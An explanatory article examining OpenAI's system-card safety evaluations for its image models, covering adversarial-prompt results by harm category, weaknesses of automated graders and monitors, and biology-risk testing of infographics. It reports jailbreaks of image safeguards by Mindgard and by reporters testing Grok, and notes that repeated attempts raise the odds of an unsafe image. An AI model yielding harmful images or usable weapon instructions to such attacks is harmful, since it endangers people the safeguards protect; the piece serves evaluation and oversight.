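The checks caught a smaller share of the forbidden images in thinking mode, but this doesn't make the mode less safe. OpenAI trained the thinking model to respond to a hostile request with a harmless picture when it can. The model made so few forbidden images on the first run that OpenAI had to run the same prompts again to collect enough. The forbidden images it did make were probably harder to recognize, which would explain why the checks caught a smaller share. In either mode, under 1% of all images were forbidden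 ones that both checks missed.

### The September 2026 test

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 by giving the whole system hostile prompts and classifying each result as a safe image, a blocked request or image, or an unsafe image that the user would have seen. It tested two versions, Sunburst and Flare, and gave the same prompts to Images 2.0 for comparison. The table shows the share of prompts that ended in an unsafe image.

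| Type of prompt | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
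| Other, such as religious figures | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

The April and September results aren't directly comparable. By April's method, about 0.87% of Images 2.0's standard-mode images were forbidden and would have got past the checks, but in September its figure was 1.64%. Comparing April's 0.87% with Sunburst's 1.09% would make the newer model look worse, although it did better when OpenAI gave both models the same prompts.

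It is also unclear whether Images 2.5 is safer. OpenAI tested each difference for statistical significance, and none of the differences in unsafe images were significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance. The company notes this about the categories where the new model did slightly worse, but it also applies to those where it did better. Some of the differences may come from very few images. For example, one unsafe image among 39 prompts would give the 2.56% for extremism.

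The other outcomes differ more between categories. Sunburst produced a safe image for 87.7% of the hate prompts but for only 10.4% of the sexual ones. OpenAI's checks blocked nearly all the rest of the sexual prompts. Protection against sexual images therefore depends much more on these checks, and a fault in them would probably do more damage in that category.

The September table has no separate row for sexual images of children. OpenAI says it runs several evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but its red teamers can't try to make the model produce such images because American law prohibits creating them, even to test a safeguard. For its new child-abuse classifier, OpenAI used images from past cases through its partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

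Images 2.6 has its own system card, which covers evaluations, safeguards and marks of origin, according to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. The results for Images 2.5 may not apply to the newer model, partly because it also makes animated GIFs. An animation could be harmful even if each frame looks harmless.

### How far to trust the percentages

In both tests, software classified images as safe or unsafe. For Images 2.0, the software graded each image ten times and OpenAI used the consensus. Repeated grading reduces random errors, but not consistent ones such as misapplying a rule or missing the same detail each time.

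The more serious problem is that the grader and the monitor may miss the same images. Suppose the grader missed another 50 forbidden images in the April test and the checks caught only ten of them. The true recall in standard mode would then be 668 out of 735, or 91%, instead of 96.1%. The grader could also be too strict, which would make the model look worse than it is. OpenAI acknowledges in the September card that its automated labels may contain errors. Having people label a random sample of the images would help show how large those errors are, although people also disagree about cases that depend on intent.

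Neither card gives the number of harmless requests the checks refuse. The results are hard to judge without this figure, because a system that blocked everything would also show no unsafe images. OpenAI did publish a false-alarm rate for DALL·E 3's image classifier, and it could easily have tested innocent prompts alongside the hostile ones.

OpenAI's test set is also fixed, so the score doesn't cover the new tricks that users keep inventing. In June 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, got ChatGPT to make graphic images by slightly changing a popular joke prompt. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Malwarebytes, which sells security software, Mindgard altered the prompt again and still got worrying results.

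Real users can also try many times. If each hostile prompt had an independent 1.09% chance of producing an unsafe image, 100 prompts would have about a two-in-three chance of producing at least one. Later review of accounts is therefore important, because a single refused prompt is often an innocent mistake, while 100 in one evening are good grounds for suspending a user before they get an unsafe image.

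The largest unknown is how often people write such prompts. If one request in 10,000 were as hostile as those in the test, Sunburst's rate would mean about 4,400 unsafe images among the 4 billion people make each week. If it were one in a million, there would be about 44. OpenAI warns that its test results don't represent ordinary use, but it can estimate the real number much better than anyone else could, by reviewing a random sample, as in 2022.

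These tests are still more informative than OpenAI's May 2022 figures, which included no estimate of recall. They also suggest that the checks make a large difference. For comparison, Malwarebytes cites a test in which reporters got sexualized images from Grok with 45 of 55 prompts. Five days later, 29 of 43 still worked, even though the reporters had said that the people shown did not consent. The reporters chose their own prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.52% for sexual prompts, but such a large gap probably reflects a real difference in the safeguards.

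### Dangerous instructions in a picture

Images 2.0 also raised the concern that usable instructions for something dangerous could appear in an infographic, where a filter that checks only ChatGPT's written answers would miss them. DALL·E 3's chemical weapon diagrams had been inaccurate, but Images 2.0 can draw dense, readable text, and its thinking mode can look things up on the web.

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI asked it for pictures that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biological toxins, then showed the pictures to an expert on biological weapons. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged them accurate enough that they might help.

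OpenAI responded by treating the model as if it had "High" capability in biology, a level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and had the monitor apply it to all of the model's inputs and outputs. It tested the monitor on 772 images of this kind and reported that precision and recall were comparable to those of its checks on text, but gave neither figure. It also passes the monitor's findings to the systems and reviewers that look for continuing misuse.

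OpenAI gave everyone access to Images 2.0 at once and restricted what they could make, rather than opening it only to vetted users at first. This is a reasonable choice if the monitor that enforces the restrictions works well. A novice who wants to make a toxin could pass most of the checks on identity and purpose that developers use, but the image restrictions would still apply. The monitor may also block legitimate requests, such as a biology teacher's diagram, and OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens.

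OpenAI tested Images 2.5 differently, using questions from its existing biology and cybersecurity tests for language models. It had the image model write its reasoning and answer inside a picture, and graded only the final answer. Neither version reached the High threshold in either field.

The September result is consistent with the April finding. The September test measured how well the model answered set questions, while the expert in April judged whether particular pictures could help a beginner. A model can fall short of the threshold and still draw a few pictures that would help. OpenAI kept the biological precautions for Images 2.5, which seems right, since a model that draws more accurate infographics is probably at least as useful to a beginner.
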